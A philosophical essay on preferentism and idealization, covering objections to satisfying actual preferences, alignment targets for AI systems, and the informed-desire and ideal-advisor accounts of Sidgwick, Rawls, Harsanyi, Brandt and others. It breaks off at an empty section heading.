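# Do idealized and reflective preferences answer the critics of preferentism?

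## What preferentism claims, what its critics object to, and how idealization replies

Preferentism is the view that things are good for people because they satisfy people's preferences. The term comes from the philosophy of well-being, but in artificial intelligence (AI) it means the view that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of the people they serve. Critics of both views point out that satisfying some preferences seems to do people no good. People want food that will make them ill, crave a drug they wish they had never tried, or settle for very little because they have never had more. The usual defence, which philosophers call idealization, is to count only what a person would prefer with better information and clearer thinking. Its success depends largely on whether anyone can describe those improved conditions without already assuming what people ought to want.

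### A theory of a person's good and a target for AI

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee, whereas merely desiring tea involves no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference is an evaluation and always belongs to some agent, unlike the impersonal claim that tea is better than coffee. Logicians write $A \succ B$ when a person prefers $A$ to $B$ and $A \sim B$ when the person is indifferent between them. They usually assume completeness, meaning that for any two options $A$ and $B$, one of $A \succ B$, $B \succ A$ or $A \sim B$ holds.

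The notation leaves open what kind of mental state a preference is. It might be a disposition to choose one option over another, a greater liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. A smoker who buys a packet while judging it better not to has the disposition without the judgment. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks economists use the word to mean the all-things-considered judgment. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects that account and denies that economics needs an explicit definition of this sort.

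Preferentism is a theory of what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means. Its standard rivals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, are hedonism, on which only pleasure counts, and objective list theories, which allow other things to be good for people too. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, treats "preferentism" as another name for the theory that a person's good consists in getting what the person wants. A person gets what they want, in this sense, when the wanted state of affairs comes about, even if they feel no satisfaction or never learn of it. On the simplest version, someone who hopes that a stranger on a train will recover from an illness is better off when the stranger recovers, even if the two never meet again. Many people find that hard to believe. The stranger's health seems to have nothing to do with the hoper's own life,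 and more information would not change that, so the case is little help in assessing idealization.

A large part of preferentism's appeal comes from the thought that nothing can be good for a person who would remain forever indifferent to it. Kelley, in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, calls a principle of this kind the resonance constraint: there must be a positive connection between a person and whatever is basically good for that person. In the philosopher Peter Railton's well-known statement of the thought, what is valuable for someone must connect with what that person would find attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". That qualification is a form of idealization, so idealization was already part of one of the main reasons for holding the theory rather than a later addition to it.

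In AI the word has a wider meaning. AI alignment is the technical project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that its dominant practice is preferentist. They attribute four theses to it:

- Human behaviour approximately maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, and a utility or reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) can represent those preferences.
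- Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A system aligned with one person acts so as to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- A system aligned with several people acts so as to maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these as a cluster rather than a single theory, but they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, raters compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to score outputs in a way that predicts those comparisons, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high scores.

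Only the last two theses concern what AI should serve, and neither entails preferentism about well-being or follows from it. A designer might follow people's preferences out of respect for their autonomy, or because choices are the data available, without holding any view about what makes a life go well. Someone could also think that satisfying a cruel wish benefits the person who has it and still not want an AI to carry it out.

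The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the options for designers in a list that later work on alignment has often reused. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six things with which an AI system might align:

| Target | What the system does | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
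| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows the person to prefer | People prefer things that harm them, try to control or hurt others, and adapt to deprivation |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want it to do if rational and informed | Good information and reasoning are compatible with harmful ends |
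| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | Serving one person's interest can wrong others, and interests need weighing against each other |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Which values, and who gets to choose them |

Informed preferences are meant to fix the problems with revealed preferences. Gabriel grants that they would remove many errors due to ignorance and bad reasoning, but sees two problems. First, the designer must apply some corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. Second, if David Hume was right that reason and information are compatible with any end, the filter will let through self-destructive and malicious aims. Gabriel ends up favouring values instead.

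The options have rough technical counterparts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) matches revealed preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It also suggests that methods that try to remove people's cognitive biases might be attempts to recover informed preferences. On that reading, engineers who correct for biases are already idealizing preferences.

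### Six objections to actual preferences

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". The philosophical literature supports a slightly longer list of objections.

1. Preferences can rest on ignorance or error. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie, unaware of a recently developed and severe allergy to cherries. The longing is for the pie itself, so a rule that counted only what people want for its own sake would not exclude it. Eating the slice satisfies the preference and makes the eater ill.

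2. Deprivation or manipulation can produce preferences. Suppose subliminal advertising brainwashes someone into wanting a silly gadget. It is doubtful that getting the gadget does that person any good. The graver version comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people whose lives have offered few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people raised in comfort. They may want little and get it. They need not be wrong about any fact that would change their minds.

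3. People can disown their own desires. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one. Derek Parfit sharpened the case with an offer: he will inject you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply all the injections you need. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, you should accept, since every day brings a strong desire and its immediate satisfaction. Parfit thought few people would.

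4. Preferences can conflict, have gaps and change. A woman looks forward for years to skydiving on her fortieth birthday, and when the day comes she is strongly averse to it. Which preference should her friends honour? For a gap, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security and no political freedom. A person may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent, because a slightly better salary in one place would not settle the question, as it would settle a tie.

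5. Some preferences are for harm to others. A shopkeeper wants the rival across the street to go bankrupt, and wants it for the pleasure of watching. Gabriel adds preferences about how other people conduct their private lives, such as their sexuality. If these count automatically, they can restrict the freedom of the people they are about.

6. Preferences rest on reasons and values, so they are not basic. Someone prefers one film to another for this evening because it seems artistic enough to be worth watching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people construct their preferences from evaluative judgments of this sort, and that a bare ranking leaves out the part that explains it. There is an older version about well-being, the Euthyphro objection, named after a dialogue of Plato's. We seem to want things because they are good for us, whereas preferentism implies that they are good for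 us because we want them.

The objections affect the two uses of preferentism differently. A theorist of well-being can accept that the shopkeeper is better off when the rival fails. Heathwood describes this reply and notes that everyone can still condemn the desire on moral grounds. A designer cannot use this reply, because the dispute is about what the machine does. When preferences have gaps, it is harder to say whether the theorist or the designer has the bigger problem. A theory of well-being can perhaps admit that neither country is better for the emigrant, but an assistant that must either book a flight or not book it needs some policy, even if the policy is to hand the decision back.

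### The reply as a schema

The standard answer to the pie is that anyone who knew about the allergy would not want the slice. Generalized, it becomes a schema:

> x is good for A if, and because, A would favour x under conditions C.

The word "because" makes this a theory of what a person's good is, since it means that A's favouring x under C explains why x is good. To rule out the pie, the schema must also be complete, so that nothing is good for A in itself unless A would favour it under C. It then excludes the pie once C includes knowledge of the allergy. In the version for AI, the system should do x if, and because, A would want it to under C.

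The schema is still only the outline of a theory, with three parts left to specify. Kelley gives subjective theories of well-being a similarly general form, in which what is good for you must be "suitably connected, under the proper conditions", to your positive attitudes. Kelley observes that supporters of these theories disagree about how to specify it further.

"Favour" could mean prefer, desire, approve of, or judge good. The attitude could be towards particular things or whole lives. This difference matters in Parfit's example of an addictive drug, because a person considering their life as a whole may prefer never to become an addict, even though the addict's life would contain more satisfied desires.

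Accounts also differ in the conditions C that they set. If C is just A's current situation, the result is actualism, on which a person's actual attitudes determine their good. Heathwood reports a demanding version on which A must know and vividly appreciate all the non-evaluative facts. The philosopher Richard Arneson requires thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Others require much less. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes "ideal" preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from "informed" ones, which the person is able to form from accurate information and considered judgment. Both kinds must meet some standard of consistency, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X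 to Z). The standards for informed preferences come in degrees, and Fumagalli allows them to vary with the choice at hand.

The last slot specifies for whom the improved A favours x. James Griffin gives the example of caviar, which he might well want if his palate were trained, but which would not benefit him while it is untrained. The usual repair is to ask what the improved A would want the actual A to have, which makes the improved A an adviser.

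Some corrections of preferences don't fit the schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences contrasts refining preferences, as the schema does, with filtering or "laundering" them, which keeps actual preferences but counts only some. A rule against counting malicious preferences is a filter. Applying it doesn't require working out what the malicious person would want on reflection, but someone must still say which preferences are malicious.

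Another reason to care what an informed person would prefer is that it can be evidence of what is good for them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare is preference satisfaction but still defend economists' reliance on preferences. They argue that when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, holds that preferences can play this role whichever theory of welfare is true. This evidential use of preferences differs from the constitutive use in the schema, where the informed eater's refusal makes the pie bad for him. On the evidential use, the pie is bad for him because of the illness, and his refusal is a sign of that.

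Confusing the claim that preferences are evidence of welfare with the claim that they determine it makes idealization look stronger than it is. If well-informed people nearly always preferred what is good for them, their preferences would be very useful to a doctor or the designer of an assistant. But this would not show that preferring something makes it good, and someone who believes in objective goods could accept it. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the strategy of treating preferences as evidence does not yet fully solve economists' problem. Someone still has to show that the preferences are good evidence of welfare, which is hard without some independent idea of what welfare is.

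### Four tests

The slots can be filled in many ways, giving many theories, and a version that handles the cherry pie case well may fail badly in other cases. Four questions help to sort them.

One test of idealized preferentism is whether its verdicts about what is good for people are right. John Rawls imagined a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, Welfare, Utility and Quality of Life* develops the case so that he accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, makes no logical error, and still wants to count. Correcting his preferences for facts and logic therefore wouldn't change them. A preferentist can insist that counting grass is good for this man, and that reply has some plausibility, so the test has most force where both sides already agree on the verdict, as they do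 about the pie.

Can we state C without first deciding what is good? Heathwood reports a suspicion that people who expect full information to extinguish base or pointless desires are unconsciously building the removal of bad desires into the procedure. If they are, their conclusions depend on which things are good rather than on what people prefer. The test should not be so strict that it rules out every norm. Consistency is a norm, but it concerns how preferences fit together rather than what they are for. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden go further and call even "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" inescapably normative notions. Fumagalli concedes that reconstructing informed preferences typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare, but attributes this to the concept of welfare, which is partly evaluative on any theory. That may be right, but it still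 concedes a point to critics who suspected a hidden standard.

Idealization may not produce a determinate output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three ways in which a preference ordering can be incomplete. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, which the person could find by learning more or thinking harder. Others have several possible resolutions, and nothing settles in advance which one the person would reach. Still others have no resolution. For example, someone may be unable to say, however long they think, whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Idealization clearly helps with the first kind of gap. For the other two, C must either pick an answer arbitrarily or leave the gap open. Open gaps are not a serious problem for a theory of well-being unless the theory is supposed to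 provide a complete ranking.

The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that a fully informed version of someone may not be a person whose judgments the actual individual would recognize as authoritative. Preferentists have to answer this objection because they themselves argued that a person's good must resonate with that person, and the wishes of a vastly better-informed self may not.

The tests are hard to satisfy together. Fumagalli defends informed preferences and rejects ideal ones as untenable, which keeps C close to what people can manage and so makes authority easier to secure. But modest conditions also leave more of the original problem in place. The grass-counter easily meets them, and the shopkeeper probably does too. To be sure of excluding either man, C would have to require a sense of what is worth doing, or freedom from malice. That is thick idealization, while thin idealization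 requires only facts, logic and consistency. Thick idealization improves the verdicts because someone has already decided which aims are acceptable.

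## Correcting preferences with information: Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Harsanyi

The most influential way of specifying the improved conditions C is to give the person more information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes this full-information account. It starts with people as they are, gives them the facts about the world and about what their options would be like, and uses their resulting preferences to determine what those options are worth to their actual selves. One of Sobel's examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Information can also create desires. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to try it might love it.

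Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Richard Brandt among the theorists who developed or endorsed accounts of this kind. Their accounts all require more than true beliefs, and most of the problems come from these extra requirements.

### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. For simplicity, Sidgwick considers only what someone wants for its own sake and for himself. The obvious objection is that people want things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, or revenge when reconciliation would serve them better. Sidgwick explains that they foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance, so the knowledge does too little to weaken their desire. The thing itself may also disappoint them once they have it, whatever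 its effects. Sidgwick concludes that actual desire shows only what seems good.

His replacement has two stages. In the first, a particular result is desirable if a person would desire it when they judge it attainable and have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. He includes attainability because prudent people suppress desires for things beyond their power, such as perfect health, without thinking those things any less good.

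A person's good on the whole must also take in consequences. Sidgwick rejects the view that a man has chosen well if he never regrets the results, because some conduct changes what people want, and a man who has lost the desire for anything better may live "the life of a contented pig" until he dies. Sidgwick therefore defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now want and pursue, all things considered, if he correctly foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realized them in imagination.

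Asking what a man would want now helps if he has not yet sunk into the life of a contented pig. It helps less if he already has, because his present desires are the pig's and a perfect forecast may not change them. Sidgwick describes such people as desiring their lesser good more than their greater, which assumes a ranking of goods that does not come from their present desires. The word "adequately" raises a similar difficulty. A person could picture next year's pain in perfect detail and still care about it less than today's. Sidgwick would call this irrational, since he thinks equal regard for all moments of one's conscious life is essential to rational conduct. But if it also counts as failing to realize the pain adequately, then his definition contains a norm of prudence as well as a forecast.

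Sidgwick says that the ideal element in his first definition is "entirely interpretable in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical" and involves no judgment of value and no "dictate of Reason". This suits preferentism well. But he then says that it fits common sense better to treat the calm desire for one's own good as authoritative, as the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler did. On that view, the desire carries an implicit rational command to pursue one's good when another desire conflicts with it. Sidgwick therefore offers a second definition, on which my ultimate good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. His table of contents fits the second definition, since it glosses "good" as "desirable" or "reasonably desired". If the champagne drinker foresees and imagines everything and still wants the champagne on the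 whole, the first definition makes it good for him, whereas the second leaves room to say that his desire is unreasonable.

### Rawls's plans and Harsanyi's true preferences

Rawls took up Sidgwick's idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to plans of life. A person's rational plan is the one he would choose with deliberative rationality. He considers, in light of all the relevant facts, what carrying out each plan would be like, and works out which would best realize his more fundamental desires. Rawls assumes that the person reasons without error and that his knowledge is accurate and complete.

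Rawls relies on principles of rational choice as well as information, because the person chooses only among plans that satisfy those principles. They require him to take the most effective means to his ends, to prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and to prefer the plan more likely to succeed when the aims are much the same. These norms are thin because they concern how well a plan serves a person's aims, not which aims he should have, so the man who counts blades of grass can satisfy all of them. Rawls also recognizes that deliberation takes time and effort, and that real people should stop when further thought is no longer worth the trouble. How they should act on what they know is therefore a separate question from which plan is best for them.

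Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, had a different purpose. He wanted to know which preferences should count in the total that utilitarians say we should maximize. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he distinguishes the manifest preferences that people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition is the hardest to keep free of values, because we can't say which state of mind is better for choosing without some idea of what choosing well is. Calm is not always better, for example, since a frightened person sometimes takes a danger as seriously as it deserves when a calm person does not.

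Harsanyi then excludes from the total any true preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. His reason is that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person gives nobody a reason to help him hurt another. He does not claim that these preferences would disappear if people knew more. This is a filter of the kind described earlier, applied after correcting for information. A utilitarian can coherently use one, but it means that a moral principle, not better information, excludes the shopkeeper's wish to watch his rival go bankrupt.

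### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt tried hardest to correct desires using only facts and logic. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, sees this as an attempt to escape a complaint against Rawls. Critics had said that Rawls's original position, an imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice, was biased from the start towards a liberal democratic answer. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test of desires meant to avoid this bias. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, a misleading name because it doesn't require a therapist. He defined it, in a passage quoted in Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, as a process of "confronting desires with relevant information" by representing that information repeatedly, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate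 time".

It goes roughly as follows.

1. Collect the relevant information that is available. It is available if the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence or logic supports it. It is relevant if thinking of it would change how attractive some act or outcome is to the person. This is a causal notion, so Brandt needs to exclude accidents. If I recited the multiplication table at every thought of a martini, I might well want martinis less, but arithmetic is no criticism of martinis. He therefore requires the thought to have its effect because of its content.
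2. Represent the information vividly. The person holds it at the centre of attention, in full detail, without doubting that it is true.
3. Do this repeatedly and at suitable moments. A smoker who thinks about cancer only in a doctor's waiting room never joins the thought to the wish for a cigarette.
4. Keep other influences out. Brandt excludes the prestige of other people, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these might bring in somebody's values.
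5. See which desires remain. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it could not survive.

Piper imagines a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but does not worry because sixty is so far off. He has no false belief to correct. If Brandt's procedure works, it gives this knowledge enough force to extinguish his desire to start smoking. Sidgwick's champagne example raises the same problem, but Brandt adds a way to produce the missing feeling.

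Brandt (1998), in *The Rational Criticism of Preferences*, also offers a psychological theory of why this correction should work. He holds that people come to want a kind of event more when it has accompanied pleasant events in the past, which psychologists call conditioning by contiguity. (Thirst and hunger are different, because chemical imbalances in the body fix them.) Such learning can go wrong when it generalizes from an abnormal case, so a child bitten by one vicious dog may avoid dogs for life. Thinking about many friendly dogs, vividly and often enough, should weaken the aversion. Brandt also lists other defects in how preferences form, including the influence of passing moods or appetites, the suggestions of teachers, a failure to notice differences between things, overlooking something unpleasant about what one wants, and false or unjustified beliefs.

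### A job in Los Angeles

The method is at its best when a desire depends on a false belief. Suppose that a professor receives a job offer from a university in Los Angeles and wants to accept it because the professor's daughter has asthma and the climate there will, the professor thinks, help her to breathe. In fact the only houses the family could afford are in a district with severe smog. The desire for the job is derived. It comes from a desire for the daughter's health together with a belief about Los Angeles:

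> desire that the daughter breathe more easily + belief that moving will bring this about → desire for the job

Correcting the belief removes the basis for the professor's desire for the job, without anyone telling the professor what to want. The desire for the daughter's health is unchanged, and it is the reason the smog matters.

The word "relevant" needs no outside standard here either. Smog is relevant because it affects the daughter's breathing, and the number of palm trees on campus is irrelevant unless the professor happens to care about palm trees. Vividness and repetition don't matter much, since being told once may be enough. Sennett thinks it hardly needs arguing that facts and logic can influence such desires. He quotes Stuart Rosenbaum, who goes further and holds that these desires simply are beliefs that pursuing one thing will help a person get another.

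So the first of the six objections, about ignorance and error, has a good answer. The cherry pie case needs slightly more explanation, because the eater wants the pie for its own sake. He may still want it after learning about the allergy, but he now prefers not to eat it, because he knows it would make him ill and he wants to avoid that much more than he wants the pie.

### What facts do to basic desires

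Suppose the professor also wants to belong to a famous department for its own sake, not for the salary or anything else that fame would bring. Brandt calls a desire intrinsic if it would persist when the person wasn't thinking about the probable consequences of getting the thing desired. This desire doesn't depend on beliefs about consequences, so correcting those beliefs cannot show that it is misplaced. Dwelling on the facts about famous departments may or may not make it fade. In the asthma case the facts gave the professor a reason to stop wanting the job, but here they may only cause the desire to stop, and it takes further argument to show that a desire lost in this way was a bad one.

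A desire's survival is an equally doubtful sign of its merit. Brandt accepts that some desires, learned very firmly at an early age, will resist the process, and that his definition makes them rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire, as would an alcoholic who has lost his family and job through drinking. Sennett calls it speculation at best to reply that neither has really taken in the facts, and it would beg the question to treat a surviving desire as proof that the person had not represented the facts vividly enough.

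Brandt can point out that by "rational" he means only "not irrational", so calling a desire rational says little in its favor. Sennett replies that this leaves out a third possibility. Perhaps the desires that the process creates or strengthens are rational, those that it weakens are irrational, and those that it does not affect are neither. That amendment seems sensible, but it would be hard for Brandt to adopt. He wants to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, and if many of people's most stubborn desires were neither rational nor irrational, the replacement would leave out a great deal.

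The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Sennett also quotes, suggests using more powerful techniques on "clearly mistaken desires". This would remove the alcoholic's craving, but someone would have to decide which desires are clearly mistaken before the treatment started, and the treatment was supposed to be how we find that out.

### How vivid is ideally vivid?

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman argued that there is no single way of representing a fact vividly. A person can put the same fact into words, pictures or figures, and however vivid these are, they can have different effects on what the person wants. If nine in ten patients survive an operation, one patient might picture herself walking out of the hospital while another pictures his own funeral. Both have represented the odds truthfully, but they may well form opposite preferences about having the operation.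 Unless something makes one representation the right one, there is no fact about what a person would want after representing the facts in an ideally vivid way.

Brandt might answer that the patient should use every representation, but that leaves open how long to spend on each. Nine minutes on recovery for every minute on the funeral would match the odds. Someone who thinks death deserves more attention than its probability suggests would divide the time differently, and their disagreement would be about how much each outcome ought to weigh. Sobel offers a better answer for experiences. He thinks the point of giving people information is to let them understand accurately what an option would be like, so the best representation of the taste of pineapple is whatever comes closest to tasting it. This gives "ideally vivid" a fairly neutral meaning, but it helps less with things that people care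 about apart from how they feel, such as whether a spouse is secretly unfaithful, because life with a perfectly deceptive spouse would feel the same as life with a faithful one.

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard worries that vividly imagining the facts can destroy a sound desire. People who enjoy dining in company might stop wanting to if they vividly and repeatedly pictured what was going on in everyone's digestive tract. An honest civil servant who refuses bribes might start accepting them if he dwelt on everything the money would buy. In both cases the information is true and available, and it changes the desire through its content, so it seems to be relevant by Brandt's causal criterion. Yet few people would conclude that the wish to dine with friends had been irrational.

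Brandt could reply that the process has stopped too soon. The diner should also picture the conversation and the pleasure of company, and disgust often fades with repetition. The civil servant should picture the people whom corruption harms. This may well preserve both desires, but that depends on how squeamish the diner is and how tempting the civil servant finds money. Brandt could also accept the result and say that a desire that cannot withstand the facts is irrational, even though that sounds odd. Or he could define "relevant" more narrowly, so that facts about digestion have no bearing on whether a dinner is worth attending. I think most people would agree that they have no bearing, because they already have a view about what makes dinners worth attending. In Peter Railton's version of the theory, the informed self advises the uninformed one. This avoids the diner's problem, since a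 disgusted adviser can still recommend the dinner.

### Extinguishing a desire and seeing through it

Piper thinks that Brandt confuses deliberation with conditioning. In deliberation, a person considers a fact and judges what it counts for or against, whereas in conditioning the fact affects the person's associations regardless of how good a reason it is. Piper concludes that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

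Piper distinguishes two readings of the test. On what she calls the democratic interpretation, surviving the test makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survives. On the elite interpretation, a desire survives because the person recognizes that it is rational. Piper thinks Brandt chose the democratic one, with unfortunate results. The elite interpretation would handle the case of Gibbard's diner well, since he could notice his disgust and see that it was no reason to stay at home. But a person can recognize a desire as rational only if something other than survival makes it rational, and Brandt would then have to explain what that is. This is the Euthyphro problem from the earlier list of objections, applied to "rational" instead of "good".

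Piper also attacks the idea of extinction. One can imagine almost any desire fading with enough repetition, which threatens to make them all irrational. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper answers that "would" already concerns imagined conditions, so "actually" adds nothing. If Brandt had written "will", there would be a real distinction, but he would have to wait and see what happened to each desire. He could not then claim in advance, as he wants to, that benevolent desires are rational.

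The first half of this argument seems too quick. A sugar cube would dissolve in water and a marble would not, even if nobody ever tests them, and being able to imagine the marble dissolving doesn't make it soluble. Brandt can likewise distinguish what the laws of psychology imply from what anyone can imagine. Piper's point about the evidence is stronger. If the rationality of benevolence depends on what would happen to it after prolonged and vivid exposure to the facts, then the claim that benevolence is rational is a psychological prediction, which a philosopher can't establish by reflection alone.

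Sennett points out that many of the therapies from which Brandt draws his psychological evidence combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis. Brandt excludes such aids, so the success of those therapies doesn't show what facts can do alone. The elements he keeps are not purely cognitive either. Hearing evidence for the tenth time does not normally make a belief better founded, so it is unclear why repetition should make a desire more rational. Drugs, rewards and conditioning also change desires, and Sennett asks why the changes that information produces should have special standing. With beliefs there is an answer, because responding to evidence is part of what beliefs are for, and a drug changes them only by disrupting that. Brandt would need a similar argument about desires. He excluded prestige and reward because they might bring in values, but that doesn't show that whatever is left reveals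 a person's good.

### Can Brandt define the problem away?

Many of these objections assume that we can already tell whether a desire is rational. Brandt replies that he was offering a reforming definition, a proposal to replace a vague term with a clearer one, and was never trying to capture what people ordinarily mean. Sennett reports the two claims behind this definition. The first is that any identifiable point that can be made in a sentence containing "good" can also be made in one containing "rationally desired" and no value word. The second is that the new vocabulary lets us say things that the old one did not. If so, observing that the alcoholic's craving does not sound rational does not refute Brandt, just as observing that whales were once called fish does not refute a zoologist.

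This is a fair reply to objections from usage. It is weaker against someone who asks why the new term should guide anybody. Sennett invokes R. M. Hare, who held that calling something good partly prescribes it. If prescribing is one of the identifiable points "good" serves to make, a purely factual replacement loses it. If it isn't, Brandt seems to be counting only the points his replacement can preserve, and his claim becomes trivial. Gibbard's civil servant could accept that his aversion to bribes would not survive cognitive psychotherapy and still wonder whether to keep it.

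Brandt gives reasons to care about having rational desires. Piper finds three and notes that all appeal to the person's own interest or comfort. For example, acting on full information tends to satisfy more of one's desires, and irrational desires get in the way of other desires, as when someone longs for a holiday in the Bahamas but has an irrational aversion to going outside. That person has a reason to lose the aversion because it keeps them from going to the Bahamas, and they would have the same reason even if the aversion could survive any amount of information. The civil servant's honesty keeps him from making a good deal of money, so by the same reasoning he should give up his honesty too, unless he cares more about being honest than about being rich.

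## The ideal advisor and the authority of its advice

Giving people information changes what they need as well as what they want. Someone who knows everything has no use for a dictionary, a warning or a second opinion, but people who know less do. Several philosophers therefore turned from what a fully informed person would want for herself to what she would want for her actual, uninformed self. On this view, the informed self is an ideal advisor, and her wishes for the actual person determine that person's good.

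### Needs that information removes

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin. In fact it contains petrol. Information easily corrects his wish to drink from the glass, but he would also benefit from finding out what is in it. The simplest full-information account has trouble with that benefit:

> x is good for A if and only if A would want x if A were fully informed and reasoned without error.

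Suppose a man is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. Finding out what is in the glass would stop him. But if he were fully informed, he would already know what was in it and so would have no wish to find out. An account on which something is good for a person only if he would want it when fully informed therefore implies that finding out would do this man no good.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name from a 1978 paper by Robert Shope. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes Robert Johnson, who explains it as overlooking ways in which the thing being analyzed depends on the parts of the conditional. Here the condition "if A were fully informed" removes the ignorance that made finding out worthwhile. The same mistake can also lead an analysis to count something as good for a person when it isn't.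 A person who knew every language might want a shelf of untranslated Sanskrit poetry, which would be useless to her actual self.

Michael Smith adapted an example of Gary Watson's to show how to avoid the mistake. A woman loses a game of squash so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, compares two ways of working out what she has reason to do. On the example model, she should do what a fully rational version of herself would want to do in her place, which is to go over and shake hands. But if the actual player goes over, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. On the advice model, the rational version takes the actual player's anger into account and wants her to walk off the court and calm down.

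Smith was writing about reasons for action, but the same change repairs the account of a person's good. The fully informed man doesn't need to investigate the glass, but he would want his ignorant self to. Southwood has proposed a similar change to contractualism, which derives moral principles from what people would agree to in idealized conditions.

It matters that the advisor never talks to the person being advised. Hyun discusses Kate Manne's theory that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her. Hyun imagines a lonely, extremely introverted woman who has good reason to ring an old friend but needs weeks to recover from any conversation. After talking to the advisor, she would not want to ring her friend, so the theory implies that she has no reason to. Smith's account avoids this problem because it depends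 only on what the advisor would wish for the actual person, who never has to hear the advice.

The advisor needs to know which of the person's desires to take as given. Smith allows that a preference for wine over beer can be part of someone's circumstances, but Tubert points out that he offers no general rule. Tubert proposes holding fixed the person's capabilities and unmotivated desires, meaning those that do not rest on other desires. The wish to drink from this glass rests on the wish for gin, so the advisor can correct it. A sudden craving for pickles rests on no other desire, so the advisor takes it as given.

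This rule is thin, as preferentists would like, but it does not specify what the advisor should do with a desire once she has held it fixed. The squash player's urge to hit her opponent may be as basic as a craving for pickles, yet the advisor is supposed to help satisfy the craving and frustrate the urge. If the player also wants to avoid injuring people or to keep her club membership, those desires can explain the difference. Without such desires, an advisor with only facts and logic has no obvious ground for advising her to leave the court.

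The advice model also weakens the connection with motivation. Johnson objects that the advisor's desire is only for someone else to do something, so it isn't a desire to act. Sobel adds that sometimes neither self would act on the reason, because the actual player may not be aware of it and the rational player isn't angry and doesn't need to leave. Tubert replies that it is enough if the actual player could act on it, given her existing desires and capacities, and that an advisor wouldn't recommend something she couldn't respond to. But then someone who can't respond to a consideration gets no advice based on it, however important it is.

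### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

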